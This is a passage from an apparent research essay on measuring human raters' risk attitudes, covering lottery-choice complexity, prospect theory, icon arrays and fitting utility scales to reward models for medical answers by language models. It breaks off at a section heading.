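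Enke and Shubatt, in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, tried to measure what makes such choices hard, using a million decisions in 11,000 problems. The most important feature was the average size of the difference between two gambles' payoffs, minus the difference between their average payoffs. With u(B) = 0.8, G beats S by 0.2 in 90 percent of cases and loses by 0.8 in the other 10 percent. The average size of the difference is 0.26, but the averages of S and G differ by only 0.1. The remaining 0.16 comes from advantages and disadvantages that the rater has to weigh against each other. It would be zero if one option were at least as good in every case.

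Complexity in this sense accounted for more of the estimated errors than closeness to indifference did. It can also make people look more averse to risk than they are. Every useful standard gamble involves such a trade-off, so researchers can't eliminate the difficulty, but they can reduce it by making the worst outcome milder.

### Tastes or mistakes?

If people overweight rare harms because they especially want to avoid them, a developer may want a model that respects this preference. But if they do so because gambles are hard to evaluate, copying the pattern would build their mistakes into the model. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tried to separate these explanations by removing the risk.

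Participants valued sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes contained $25 each and 10 were empty. The lottery version paid the contents of one random box. The "mirror" version paid the average of all the boxes, $22.50, for certain, so valuing it at any other amount was a mistake. Participants chose between the set and each amount in a rising list, and the point where they switched gave their valuation.

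In the main experiment, 184 people valued 12 lotteries and their mirrors. They overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones, and did the reverse for losses, as prospect theory predicts. But this pattern was about 97 percent as strong for the mirrors as for the lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80 percent as strong. People who made larger errors on mirrors also departed further from average values on lotteries (r = 0.68). Only 14 percent of participants showed the pattern for lotteries but not for mirrors.

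Oprea concluded that the pattern comes largely from the difficulty of the valuations and is weak evidence about people's taste for risk. In a further test, participants named their valuation directly instead of choosing from a list. This change affected valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did, so it could be a mistake to treat a single question format as neutral.

#### Were participants confused?

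*Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity Comment* re-analyses the original study's data and argues that many participants misunderstood the task. Three quarters made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors at their average and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Uri Simonsohn, a co-author of the comment, adds on the blog Data Colada that 21 percent of participants gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 above a 90 percent chance, compared with about 3 percent in earlier studies.

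Careless answers can look like probability weighting. Someone who picks a random value between $0 and $25 will on average overvalue a 10 percent chance of $25, which is worth $2.50, and undervalue a 90 percent chance, which is worth $22.50. In a standard gamble, careless answers can also hide a rater's caution. A rater with u(B) = 0.95 who picks a random switching point between 0 and 1 will on average answer 0.5, and so appear willing to accept a 50 percent risk of harm instead of 5 percent.

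In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the critics' result depends on using the median. Even among participants without a comprehension error, average valuations of mirrors differed from their true value in the direction that prospect theory predicts, and errors on mirrors still correlated with valuations of lotteries. The questions were also meant to teach the task, and error rates fell as participants received feedback. Both sides can be right about the numbers, since the median error can be zero even if a large minority make errors that mostly go in one direction.

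Bernheim and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they changed how clearly the instructions ruled out risk. In their riskless questions, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, which participants had to calculate. The table shows how often people picked the safe option, or its riskless counterpart, and how far this share fell when the researchers reduced both options to a fifth:

| Presentation | Safe choices with risk | Fall | "Safe" choices without risk | Fall |
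|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants described the options after all their choices | 76% | 17 points | 64% | 14 points |
| Participants described the options before each choice | 74% | 15 points | 55% | 6 points |
| Display similar to Oprea's | 78% | 14 points | 60% | 4 points |
| The same display with a reminder that there was no risk | 76% | 10 points | 53% | 2 points |

Clearer presentation nearly eliminated the pattern in riskless choices, but it barely changed how often people took the safe option when there was real risk. Much of the similarity between risky and riskless choices seems to come from people who thought the riskless questions involved risk. This weakens the inference from riskless choices to risky ones, but it doesn't prove that the risky choices express considered preferences, because people may find real gambles hard in ways that a riskless question can't reproduce.

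Finding errors in riskless choices would not refute prospect theory either. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, points out that Kahneman and Tversky considered departures from expected utility irrational and traced them to general features of perception that also affect riskless judgements. On this view, difficulty helps explain why people distort probabilities. Prospect theory's formulas may then describe raters' answers well but still be a bad guide to how a model should behave.

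#### Asking people how sure they are

Researchers might try to detect mistakes by asking raters how confident they are. Bernheim and colleagues found that people often gave low confidence ratings because they couldn't know what the gamble would pay, not because they doubted their choice. Enke and Graeber asked 206 people about this in a follow-up survey. In 74 percent of the answers that gave the unknown payment as the main reason for doubt, people said that not knowing the payment made the best decision hard to identify.

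Low confidence may therefore reflect a difficult choice rather than a wrong one. A rater who understands the question perfectly could still reasonably be unsure whether a 5 percent risk of harm is acceptable. Repeating such questions makes sense, but discarding them would remove the answers closest to the break-even point.

### Stated odds and experienced samples

People can learn about a gamble from a description or by drawing from it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared the two in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Half of the 100 participants read the odds. The others clicked two buttons as often as they liked to see sample outcomes, then made one choice that counted.

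One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble was chosen by 36 percent of people who read the odds and 72 percent of those who drew samples. Another problem offered a certain gain of 3 points or an 80 percent chance of gaining 4, and 36 percent of readers took the gamble, compared with 88 percent of samplers. People who read about a rare bad outcome tended to give it too much weight, while those who sampled acted as though they gave it too little.

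A meta-analysis by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) of more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people found a robust difference between choices made from described odds and choices made after sampling outcomes. The difference depended on the kind of problem, such as whether one of the options was safe. The largest cause was small samples, because people who could stop sampling whenever they wanted often stopped before they had seen every possible outcome. The difference shrank but didn't disappear when the samples matched the true odds, so some of it comes from how people use what they have seen.

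If a policy does harm 1 percent of the time, raters could give the harm too much weight when they read the probability and too little when they see sampled outputs. According to the 1992 estimates, people weigh a stated 1 percent chance of a loss as if it were 4 percent. Ten random draws will contain no harmful output about 90 percent of the time, and a rater who sees only those draws has no reason to count the harm. Showing a set of outputs that matches the odds prevents this sampling error, but the meta-analysis suggests that raters may still judge the set differently from a written description.

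The two formats may be most useful as a check on each other. A researcher could describe the policies S and G to some raters and show others sets of ten answers that match the odds. If both groups prefer S, the conclusion doesn't depend on the format. If they disagree, the raters' preferences reflect the presentation as well as the risk, but the disagreement doesn't show which format is right.

### What is harder with model outputs

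Almost all of this evidence concerns sums of money, which people can read at a glance. Model outputs take much longer. Comparing two sets of ten 300-word answers means reading 6,000 words, which takes about 25 minutes at 240 words a minute. That is nearly as long as the median of 27.5 minutes that participants in Oprea's main experiment took to complete the instructions, 28 lists of choices and a questionnaire. A rater who reads for that long may remember one striking answer better than the proportions.

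Raters may also miss an error such as a wrong dosage, and then a clearer display of the probability won't help. The researcher can ask an expert to label the error and state its likely consequence. This makes the gamble clear, but the rater then judges the expert's description more than the text, and the description's wording may affect the answer.

Very rare harms combine these problems. Few people have a feel for the tenfold difference between a risk of one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The 1992 formula's weights aren't much help either, because Tversky and Kahneman did not test probabilities this small. In 1979, they warned that people may either ignore or overweight extremely unlikely events. If a few raters ignore a risk and a few others overweight it, their average could be reasonable even though nobody judged the risk correctly.

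### Frequencies and icon arrays

"In 10 of 100 cases" is often easier to understand than "with probability 0.1", because readers can tell what the number counts. An icon array adds a picture of the 100 cases, with the 10 harmful ones in a different color. *Using Icon Arrays to Communicate Medical Risks* (Galesic, Garcia-Retamero and Gigerenzer, 2009) found that these pictures improved understanding of medical risks among people with poor number skills and people with good ones, even when the text already gave clear figures.

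But the pictures also changed how serious the risks seemed. People considered a risk less serious when it was shown as an icon array than in numbers alone, and more serious when the array had 1,000 icons instead of 100. A questionnaire should therefore use the same array size throughout, even though a risk of one in 1,000 needs a larger array than a risk of one in ten.

People can still make distorted choices when chances are given as frequencies. Oprea used boxes and Bernheim and colleagues used tickets to describe chances as counts, but participants still overweighted small chances or favoured the certain option. Clear counts mainly ensure that raters know the odds, but don't determine how raters weigh them.

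A researcher also has to say whether the 100 cases are possible outcomes for one patient or 100 different patients. In the second version, G is certain to harm ten people, and only their identities are unknown. A developer who applies expected utility and values each patient's outcome separately should give the same answer to both versions, but someone who objects to knowingly harming a definite number of people might not. Asking both versions would show whether an answer depends on uncertainty itself or on how harm is spread over users.

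### Short summaries of outcomes

Raters don't have to read every output if the researcher summarises what a policy does, as Regan and Boutilier suggested. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) built an interface that presents such summaries in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*. They asked people to imagine working in a hospital in May 2020 and to choose between policies for allocating scarce critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients.

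The researchers simulated 25 policies with British data, so a hospital could in principle carry out any of them. The interface showed two policies at a time, listing each one's total life-years saved, its overall survival probability, and the chances of surviving and of getting a bed in each of six age groups. That makes 14 outcomes per policy, or 28 per comparison. A similar display for a language model might list the share of excellent, adequate and harmful answers for each type of question.

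Each participant answered ten random questions and ten that an algorithm chose to improve the worst-case value of its final recommendation. In the last question, they compared the policies recommended from each set of answers. Among the 155 people with a preference, 94 chose the policy based on the algorithm's questions and 61 chose the one based on random questions. This supports the method of choosing questions, but it doesn't show that people understood the summaries well, since a modest advantage could appear even if many answers were careless.

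Many of the 193 participants may not have studied the comparisons closely. They took an average of 6.5 minutes for the whole questionnaire, which leaves at most 19 seconds per comparison of 28 outcomes. Only about half said they worked in healthcare. They reported indifference in only 9 percent of questions, although they were weighing survival in one age group against survival in another.

The algorithm also used two measures that the interface didn't display, the coefficients of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of survival and of access to beds across age groups. Johnston and colleagues left them out because they are hard to interpret. Participants could have judged equality from the displayed age groups, but they couldn't have known how the algorithm measured it.

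The choice of summary also affects whether a utility scale for single outputs can represent a policy score. If the score includes the coefficient of variation, the scale may not be able to represent it, because such a score can violate independence, as a taste for variety does.

A summary also hides differences within a category. Two answers may both count as "harmful" although one causes a rash and the other a death. Raters could read one typical example of each category alongside the counts, which would show what the categories mean without adding much reading. But if the examples are unusually mild or severe, the measured utility will apply to those examples rather than to the whole category.

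### Practice questions

Practice can reveal and correct misunderstandings before they affect the data. Bernheim and colleagues asked participants to fill in a table with the probability and payment for each ticket. When people did this immediately before each choice, errors on riskless questions fell from 24 to 11 percent. Participants still filled in 11 percent of the tables for risky options incorrectly. Paying the bonus only if the table was correct reduced the rate of incorrect tables from 13 to 9 percent.

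Correct understanding didn't remove the certainty effect. People with correct tables picked the safe option in 75 percent of questions, compared with 67 percent for people whose tables had errors. When the chances were reduced, these shares fell by 15 and 8 points respectively. Excluding confused raters will therefore make the data cleaner, but the remaining raters' choices still won't fit expected utility.

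In a practice question about model outputs, the researcher could ask how many of 100 patients receive the harmful answer and whether one patient receives one answer or all of them. The researcher could also add choices in which one option is clearly better, such as a 90 percent chance of the excellent answer against a 10 percent chance, with the harmful answer otherwise. Because Oprea's data include incoherent valuations, such checks are worth including after the practice as well as during it. Each additional question takes time, though, and people may become less careful as they tire.

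### Training raters to follow a preference model

Researchers can also teach raters to answer the way a learning algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery game that Knox and colleagues had used to compare judgements of results and decisions. They aimed to make people judge a path either by its summed reward or by its regret, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best ones.

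Displaying the relevant number beside each path brought choices closer to the intended rule, in groups of about 40 people. This is only possible when the researcher already knows the reward. A more practical approach was to teach people to calculate the number themselves and then stop showing it. With ten people per group, training people to use either summed reward or regret worked in the game where they had learned it. In a new game, the summed reward training still changed their choices, but the regret training didn't. Participants found the regret calculation tiring.

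In the original game, people trained to choose by summed reward followed that rule more closely, but the rewards learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what can be learned from summed-reward comparisons.

Changing only the question was easier but had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices towards summed reward, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on agreement with regret. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked which path people would prefer to start with. They wanted people to consider the value of where a path ended, including the effect of luck, but the only significant shift was towards regret. Small changes in wording can thus affect answers in ways the researcher didn't intend.

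None of these experiments taught people to handle risk. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think similar training might extend to preference models that include risk. Their participants had a score to maximise, so the researchers could change how people expressed a known reward without changing the reward itself. Raters of medical answers have no such score, and their willingness to accept harm is what the researcher wants to measure.

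Training could still teach the parts of the task that have a correct answer. Raters could learn that 10 in 100 is the same risk as 1 in 10, and that a gamble sends only one answer to each patient. They could also learn that, if they accept the independence axiom, adding the same chance of the harmful answer to both options shouldn't change their choice. A rater who hears this argument and still wants to choose differently gives the researcher evidence against using a single utility scale. If the training also told raters how much risk a good answer is worth, the researcher would measure the instructor's u(B) instead of the rater's.

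## Fitting a utility scale to the answers and testing it

Raters make mistakes about lotteries as well as about single outputs, so turning their choices into utilities requires a model of the mistakes. The simplest one is the Bradley–Terry formula with expected utilities in place of scores. If EU(L) is the expected utility of lottery L, the chance that a rater picks L over M is

$$P(L\succ M)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[EU(L)-EU(M)]/\sigma}}$$

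where a larger σ means a noisier rater. Chen and Liu derive this formula by assuming that the rater adds a random error to each lottery's expected utility and picks the higher total. The errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and the difference between two of them is logistic.

In a standard gamble the difference in expected utility is u(B) − p, where p is the gamble's chance of the excellent answer A. The table shows how often a rater with u(B) = 0.95 picks the adequate answer B for certain:

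| Chance of A in the gamble | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 82% |
| 90% | 73% | 62% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 31% | 40% |

Doubling the noise flattens the pattern, but choices still split evenly at 95 percent, as they would with any error equally likely to favour either option. A wrong assumption about the errors therefore matters less here than in comparisons of single outputs.

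The researcher needs more answers when they are noisier. For n questions near the break-even point, the standard error of u(B) is about 2σ/√n. With σ at 0.05, 16 answers give a standard error of 0.025, which is just enough to tell 0.95 from 0.90. With σ at 0.1, the same precision takes 64 answers. The questions should also fall on both sides of the break-even point, since extrapolating from one side makes the estimate depend again on the shape of the error distribution.

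Pooling raters can make disagreement look like noise. If half the raters have u(B) = 0.80, the other half have u(B) = 0.98 and nobody makes errors, choices split evenly at every probability between 0.80 and 0.98. Fitting a single curve to these choices would give a high noise estimate and a u(B) of around 0.89, which is not any rater's value. Estimating u(B) separately for each rater avoids this.

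A sure output is also a lottery, so the formula covers single outputs too, and for these it reduces to Bradley–Terry with scores equal to u/σ. So if raters maximised expected utility and were equally noisy about texts and gambles, the Bradley–Terry scores would already be utilities in other units. A researcher can check this by comparing B's break-even probability with its position on the Bradley–Terry scale, and the scores need correcting if the two differ.

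### Bending the scores of an existing reward model

Developers usually have a reward model already, so a researcher could keep its ordering and use a few lottery answers to correct the spacing. The following procedure is an illustrative construction, not an established method. It assumes that utility is an increasing function g of the score r:

$$u(y)=g(r(y)),\qquad g(r_{\text{worst}})=0,\quad g(r_{\text{best}})=1$$

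The researcher picks a few scores between the two ends, asks standard-gamble questions about outputs with those scores, and joins the estimated points with straight lines.

Suppose a reward model scores the harmful answer at 0, the poor one at 2, the adequate one at 4, the good one at 5 and the excellent one at 6. The researcher asks about the poor and adequate answers only, and collects 20 answers to each question from raters with similar attitudes to risk:

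| Answer offered for certain | Chance of the excellent answer in the gamble | Raters who chose the certain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Poor (score 2) | 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% | 20, 18, 10, 2 |
| Adequate (score 4) | 80%, 90%, 95%, 99% | 19, 15, 10, 6 |

The values that make these 160 answers most probable are about 0.70 for the poor answer, 0.95 for the adequate one and 0.05 for σ. The standard errors of the two utilities are between 0.01 and 0.02. Rescaling the scores would instead have given utilities of 0.33 and 0.67. The good answer, which nobody was asked about, is assigned 0.975, halfway between 0.95 and 1.

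The correction reverses the earlier choice between the bold model, which gives a few harmful answers, and the steady model, which gives none. The bold model averages 0.89 on the rescaled scores and the steady model 0.83, but on the fitted curve the bold model averages 0.966 and the steady model 0.975.

A curve of this kind assigns the same utility to any two outputs with the same score. If raters often overlook wrong dosages, an answer containing one may score as high as a harmless answer with clumsy wording. The researcher can look for such cases by pointing out any hidden errors, then asking people to choose between gambles on different kinds of output with equal scores.

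Scores also may not be comparable between prompts, because Bradley–Terry training on comparisons within prompts does not fix each prompt's zero point. If all the scores for another prompt were 2 points higher, its poor answer would score 4 and receive a utility of 0.95. Wang and colleagues subtract the score of a reference response to each prompt before applying their log-sigmoid, which reduces this problem if the references are about equally good. The curve also has no data beyond the best and worst scores, although training may well produce outputs that score higher than any the raters saw.

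With more answers, developers could train the reward model directly on lottery choices. The usual training loss uses the difference between two responses' scores, but this one would use the difference between two lotteries' average scores. The reward model could then learn to give different utilities to outputs that ordinary comparisons place at the same level.

### Estimating a whole curve at once

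Chen and Liu estimate utility curves for money without choosing a formula for them. They require only that utility rises with the amount, that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before (concavity), and that the curve's slope never exceeds a set limit (Lipschitz continuity). The likelihood of the answers depends on the curve only at the amounts that appear in the questions, so the method estimates utility at those amounts and joins the points with straight lines. This gives the lowest concave curve through those points.

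Estimating the utilities and the noise together is awkward because the formula contains their ratio. Chen and Liu therefore estimate the ratios themselves, θ_j = u(y_j)/σ. For K questions, they maximise

$$\ell(\theta)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\Big[1+\exp\Big(-Z_k\sum_{j=1}^{N}p^k_j\,\theta_j\Big)\Big]$$

Here Z_k is 1 if the person chose the first lottery in question k and −1 otherwise, and p^k_j is the amount by which the first lottery's chance of paying y_j exceeds the second's. This function has a single peak and the shape requirements are linear, so the problem is a convex program, which standard software solves reliably. The highest amount has a utility of 1, so its ratio is 1/σ, and dividing the other ratios by 1/σ gives their utilities.

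An infinite estimate of σ means that no permitted curve gives the chosen lotteries a higher total expected utility than the rejected ones, so the answers look random. If some curve fits every answer perfectly, the estimate of σ falls to the lowest value the researcher allowed. A perfect fit may only mean that there were too few questions to reveal a mistake.

#### Using the error bounds to choose questions

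Chen and Liu prove that the error in the ratios shrinks in proportion to √(N/K) if every change in the ratios would change the predicted answer to at least one question. Otherwise, asking more questions of the same kind may never remove the error.

For example, with five grades of medical answer, the unknowns are the utilities of the three middle grades and σ. A researcher who asks one standard gamble about each middle grade and repeats these three questions a thousand times will know three choice rates very precisely, but three rates can't determine four unknowns. Asking one of the gambles at a second probability provides a fourth rate, which is enough to estimate all four unknowns.

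The best new question therefore has differences in probability unlike those of earlier questions. To estimate a whole curve, Chen and Liu suggest working in rounds. In each round, the researcher asks a varied set of questions about the current amounts, then one question that introduces a new amount. After R rounds, the researcher has used about R amounts and asked on the order of R² questions, so the data grow faster than the number of unknowns.

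The bounds are a poor guide to how many questions to ask, because they contain the factor 2 + 2e^{2c}, where c is the largest value the researcher allows for 1/σ. If the researcher allows σ to be as small as 0.05, c is 20 and the factor is about 5 × 10¹⁷.

The simulated tests don't settle the number either. Chen and Liu simulated a person with a concave utility for amounts up to $100,000 who chose between random lotteries. Estimating σ along with the utilities worked better than fixing it at a wrong value. In a test with 200 amounts, the largest error in the ratios after 1,000 questions averaged 0.154 without a blind spot and 0.236 with one.

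But the simulated person chose almost at random. The true σ was 10 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, so the person picked the better lottery at most 52.5 percent of the time. The true ratios ranged only from 0 to 0.1, so even the smaller error exceeded the whole range. Real people make the same risky choice about 75 to 85 percent of the time when asked again, so they should need far fewer questions, though the simulations can't show how many.

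#### What concavity decides in advance

For money, a concave curve means that a person would rather have a gamble's average payout for certain than take the gamble. Texts have no amounts, so the curve needs another horizontal axis. If this is the Bradley–Terry score, with B at 0.81 of the way from C to A, concavity requires u(B) to be at least 0.81. Raters' choices can then show how much more cautious they are than the scores imply, but never that they are less cautious. A rater with u(B) = 0.70 would accept a gamble with an 80 percent chance of the excellent answer, but the fitted curve would rank the adequate answer above that gamble, and the rater's choices would be treated as noise.

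The choice of axis is arbitrary too. The calibrated scale of Balashankar and colleagues put B at 0.50 in an earlier example, and on that scale concavity would only require u(B) to be at least 0.50. A slope limit has a similar effect at the bottom of the scale, where it caps how much worse a harmful answer can be than a poor one.

Chen and Liu show that the problem remains a convex program without the concavity assumption or the slope limit. For model outputs, it is safer to require only that utility rises with quality. This is less efficient, since their simulations needed more questions when concavity wasn't assumed. But the simulated person's utility was concave, so the simulations couldn't show the harm of assuming concavity when it is false.

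### When more caution looks like more noise

Adding the same amount of noise to every lottery can make the predicted chance of a safe choice rise and then fall as a simulated person becomes more averse to risk. The economists Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester analysed this strange result in 2018.

Suppose a rater chooses between the good answer for certain and a coin toss between the excellent and adequate answers. Give the five grades the positions x = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and let their utilities be 1 − (1 − x)^k. A higher k makes a rater more cautious about every gamble. The third column uses the formula above with σ at 0.05:

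| k | u(good) | Chance of choosing the good answer, equal noise in every question | Chance with noise scaled to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.938 | 78% | 78% |
| 3 | 0.984 | 72% | 87% |
| 5 | 0.999 | 57% | 91% |
| 10 | 1.000 | 50% | 92% |

For a very cautious rater, almost all of the scale lies between the harmful answer and the rest. The differences among the top three grades are tiny compared with σ, so the model predicts that the rater will choose among them almost at random. A choice rate of 57 percent fits both k = 5, where the break-even probability for the good answer would be 0.999, and k = 1.09, where it would be 0.78.

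In 2011, Nathaniel Wilcox proposed dividing the difference in expected utility by the utility gap between the best and worst outcomes in the question, so that noise depends on what is at stake. In the last column, which uses this rule with a noise level of 0.2, more caution always means more safe choices. Apesteguia and Ballester favour models in which the attitude to risk varies from one choice to the next. In these models, too, more caution means more safe choices, but they need a separate allowance for mistakes, because no value of k explains why a rater would prefer a 10 percent chance of the excellent answer to a 90 percent chance.

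Standard gambles that always use the same best and worst outputs avoid the problem, because u(B) − p rises with u(B) and the range never changes. The problem can arise when a questionnaire mixes gambles over different ranges, as in Chen and Liu's simulations with random lotteries. Researchers who use difference questions or mild anchors should therefore check whether Wilcox's rule changes the estimated utilities.

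### Fitting raters who distort probabilities

Allowing for random errors in the model doesn't correct for a rater who consistently treats a 10 percent risk as 17 percent, and standard gambles alone can't detect this distortion. If raters weight a probability p as w(p), their choices between a middling output B and the gamble split evenly when u(B) = w(p). Any w that increases from 0 to 1 will fit these choices, because the researcher can set the utility of each middling output to match it.

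In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when the learning algorithm assumes the wrong kind of rater. A robot moves among pedestrians and chooses one of seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. For each action in each scene, the researchers ran 50 simulations and recorded the robot's distance from pedestrians, how far pedestrians had to deviate, the robot's progress, the smoothness of its path and the number of collisions. The 50 results served as the action's lottery.

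Simulated raters then chose between actions, with logistic noise. Some followed expected utility and others prospect theory, either with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters or with stronger distortions. One algorithm assumed expected utility, while the other assumed prospect theory and estimated its parameters along with the weights of the five features.

Each algorithm did better with the raters it was designed for. When raters followed expected utility, the expected-utility algorithm lost less value in new scenes, because the prospect-theory algorithm had unnecessary parameters to estimate. When raters followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory algorithm improved steadily with more data, while the expected-utility algorithm stayed at a higher loss. Tung and colleagues suggest that the expected-utility algorithm distorts the reward to explain choices that come from probability weighting.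 The same distortion occurred in the earlier example, where a rater with u(B) = 0.8 appeared to have 0.95.

These preliminary results involve no human subjects, and both algorithms had the right model available in one of the tests. Real raters may fit neither algorithm's model. The tests also compare the robot's action with the one the simulated rater would choose, which treats the rater's distortions as correct. If overweighting rare collisions is a mistake, developers might prefer to keep the estimated reward and plan with the true probabilities, an option Tung and colleagues didn't test.

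### Learning from behaviour instead of answers

Researchers can also infer attitudes to risk by watching people act. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward that would make someone's observed behaviour sensible, usually assuming that the person maximises average reward. Risk-sensitive versions also estimate the person's attitude to risk.

For an early study, *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017), Singh, Lacotte and colleagues asked ten people to follow a car in a driving simulator as closely as possible without colliding. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car performed one of four manoeuvres, selected at random. They fitted their model to one minute of each person's driving and tested it on another minute.

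The model assumes that a driver considers a set of possible probabilities for the manoeuvres and minimises the average penalty under the worst of them. It estimates this set and the weights of the penalties, such as the one for keeping too far back. Compared with a model of drivers who simply minimise the average penalty, it reduced the error in predicted following distance by 3 to 22 percent, depending on the driver. The improvement was largest for cautious drivers.

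The driver with the largest improvement kept about six car lengths back. The two models assigned this person very similar cost weights, so Singh and colleagues argue that changing the costs alone can't reproduce such behaviour. The fitted set gave the leading car a 50 to 85 percent chance of braking. The true chance was 30 percent, but nobody had told the drivers the true chances, so this person may have been cautious or may have expected more braking. A lottery with stated probabilities removes much of this ambiguity. The model also represents caution through the probabilities rather than the curvature of a utility scale, so its results don't translate into a value for u(B).

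*Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) made this approach more efficient by adapting the odds of the random events that people respond to, which the original method kept fixed. The algorithm still draws each event at random, but it gives a higher probability to events likely to produce evidence unlike what it already has, much as Chen and Liu recommend for lotteries. It learned faster and with less variation between runs.

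#### Why one environment is not enough

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, use a utility function in the vNM sense. Their person has a reward r for each step and a utility U for the total, and chooses the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[U\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big)\Big]$$

The reward describes the task, and the utility function U, applied to the total reward, describes the attitude to risk. If every action's result is certain, the choice of U doesn't affect behaviour, because any increasing U is highest when the total reward is highest.

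A person with a curved U may act differently in the same situation depending on what they have already earned. Someone who has just received 1,000 euros might choose a gamble between 150 euros and nothing over a sure 50 euros, while someone with no winnings might take the sure 50. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step task, and ten made choices that depended on their winnings so far. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would miss this pattern. However, the sample is small and unrepresentative, and this result doesn't show that expected utility explains the choices.

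Even with r known and the person's policy observed perfectly, one environment usually leaves many utility functions possible. If an engineer always makes the slow repair when the quick one works 90 percent of the time, we learn only that u(B) is at least 0.9. If the quick repair's success rate rises to 95 percent, an engineer with u(B) = 0.92 will switch and one with u(B) = 0.98 won't. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utilities that explain the same behaviour can have no optimal policy in common once the transition probabilities or the rewards change. Even within a single environment, a policy that is almost optimal under one utility can be far from optimal under the other.

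Observing the person in more environments helps identify U. With at least three states, two actions and two steps, the optimal policies for every combination of probabilities and rewards determine U uniquely. No researcher could observe all of these, but a standard gamble with an adjustable p applies the same idea with little effort, because each new p is a new environment.

Lazzati and Metelli leave to future work the harder problem of learning r and U together. The curve g above has the same form as their U, with Bradley–Terry scores in place of the known reward. For single responses, only the combined value g(r(y)) matters, so a researcher doesn't have to decide how much of it reflects the task and how much reflects the person's attitude to risk. The distinction matters if developers want to apply one person's caution to a new task.

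### Testing the fitted scale

A fitting program will return utilities whether or not raters maximise expected utility. Testing whether they do requires questions for which expected utility theory and its rivals predict different answers.

**Common-ratio questions.** A common-ratio test repeats a standard gamble after mixing both options with the harmful answer in the same proportion. Under expected utility, the break-even probability stays the same. If it falls from 0.95 to 0.88 once neither option is certain, the appeal of certainty accounted for 0.07 of the first estimate.

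Comparing choice rates instead of break-even points can be misleading. With u(B) = 0.95, p = 0.9 and σ = 0.05, a rater picks the certain answer 73 percent of the time. Cutting the chances to a fifth reduces the difference in expected utility from 0.05 to 0.01, and the formula then predicts 55 percent. The rater satisfies independence, so the fall comes entirely from noise. Such noise could account for part of the 15-point fall that Bernheim and colleagues found.

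The smaller difference also makes the break-even point harder to locate. Keeping the same precision takes four times as many answers when the chances are cut to a half, and 25 times as many when they are cut to a fifth.

Allais's pair of choices is less sensitive to this problem. In the medical version, the difference in expected utility between the two options is 0.11u(B) − 0.10 in both choices, so equal noise should produce equal choice rates. In Kahneman and Tversky's similar pair, far fewer people chose the safer option in the second choice, which equal noise can't explain.

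If raters maximise expected utility, standard gambles, difference questions and trade-off questions should all give the same scale. To test this, the researcher can fit one set of utilities to all the answers, then a separate set for each format, letting the noise differ between formats in both fits. With three middle grades and two formats, the separate fit has three extra utilities. If the formats agree and the sample of independent answers is reasonably large, twice the gain in log-likelihood from the separate fit should exceed 7.8 only 5 percent of the time.

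The pattern of disagreement between question formats can suggest a cause. If only the standard gambles give higher utilities, for example, the cause may be the certainty effect. Agreement is limited evidence that the utilities are accurate, because some errors affect every format equally. A rater who doesn't notice the wrong dosage will underestimate its harm in all of them.

**Prediction of new lotteries.** The most direct test is to predict choices that were not used in the fit, including some on which the candidate scales disagree. In the worked example, one such question offers a choice between the poor answer for certain and a coin toss between the adequate and harmful answers. With the rescaled Bradley–Terry scores, both options have an expected utility of 0.33, which predicts an even split. With the fitted curve, the poor answer has a utility of 0.70 and the coin toss an expected utility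 of 0.475, which predicts that almost everyone will take the poor answer.

The researcher can compare the fitted curve, the rescaled scores and a prospect-theory model by the probability each assigns to the held-out choices. No model can predict these choices perfectly, because raters contradict themselves. If mistakes are independent and equally common on all questions, raters who give the same answer to a repeated question 75 to 85 percent of the time choose their preferred option about 85 to 92 percent of the time, which is the highest accuracy to expect from any model.

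Holding out random answers is too easy a test, because the same outputs and probabilities also appear in the fitting data. Leaving out whole prompts tests whether the curve generalises to new texts, and leaving out one format tests whether it depends on the wording. For developers who plan to train on the result, the most relevant held-out questions compare whole policies, described by how often each gives excellent, adequate and harmful answers. These questions should include frequencies that training is likely to produce, even if no current model has them.

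## What the measured curvature means and whether to train on it

Suppose raters are indifferent between the adequate answer B and a gamble with a 95 percent chance of the excellent answer A, and the fitted scale predicts their other choices well. Their u(B) of 0.95 has two possible explanations. They may think B is nearly as good as A, so the gamble offers little gain. Or they may think A is much better than B but dislike taking chances with a patient's health. Choices between lotteries alone can't distinguish these explanations, and developers may want a model to copy the first attitude but not the second.

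### Two reasons to refuse a gamble

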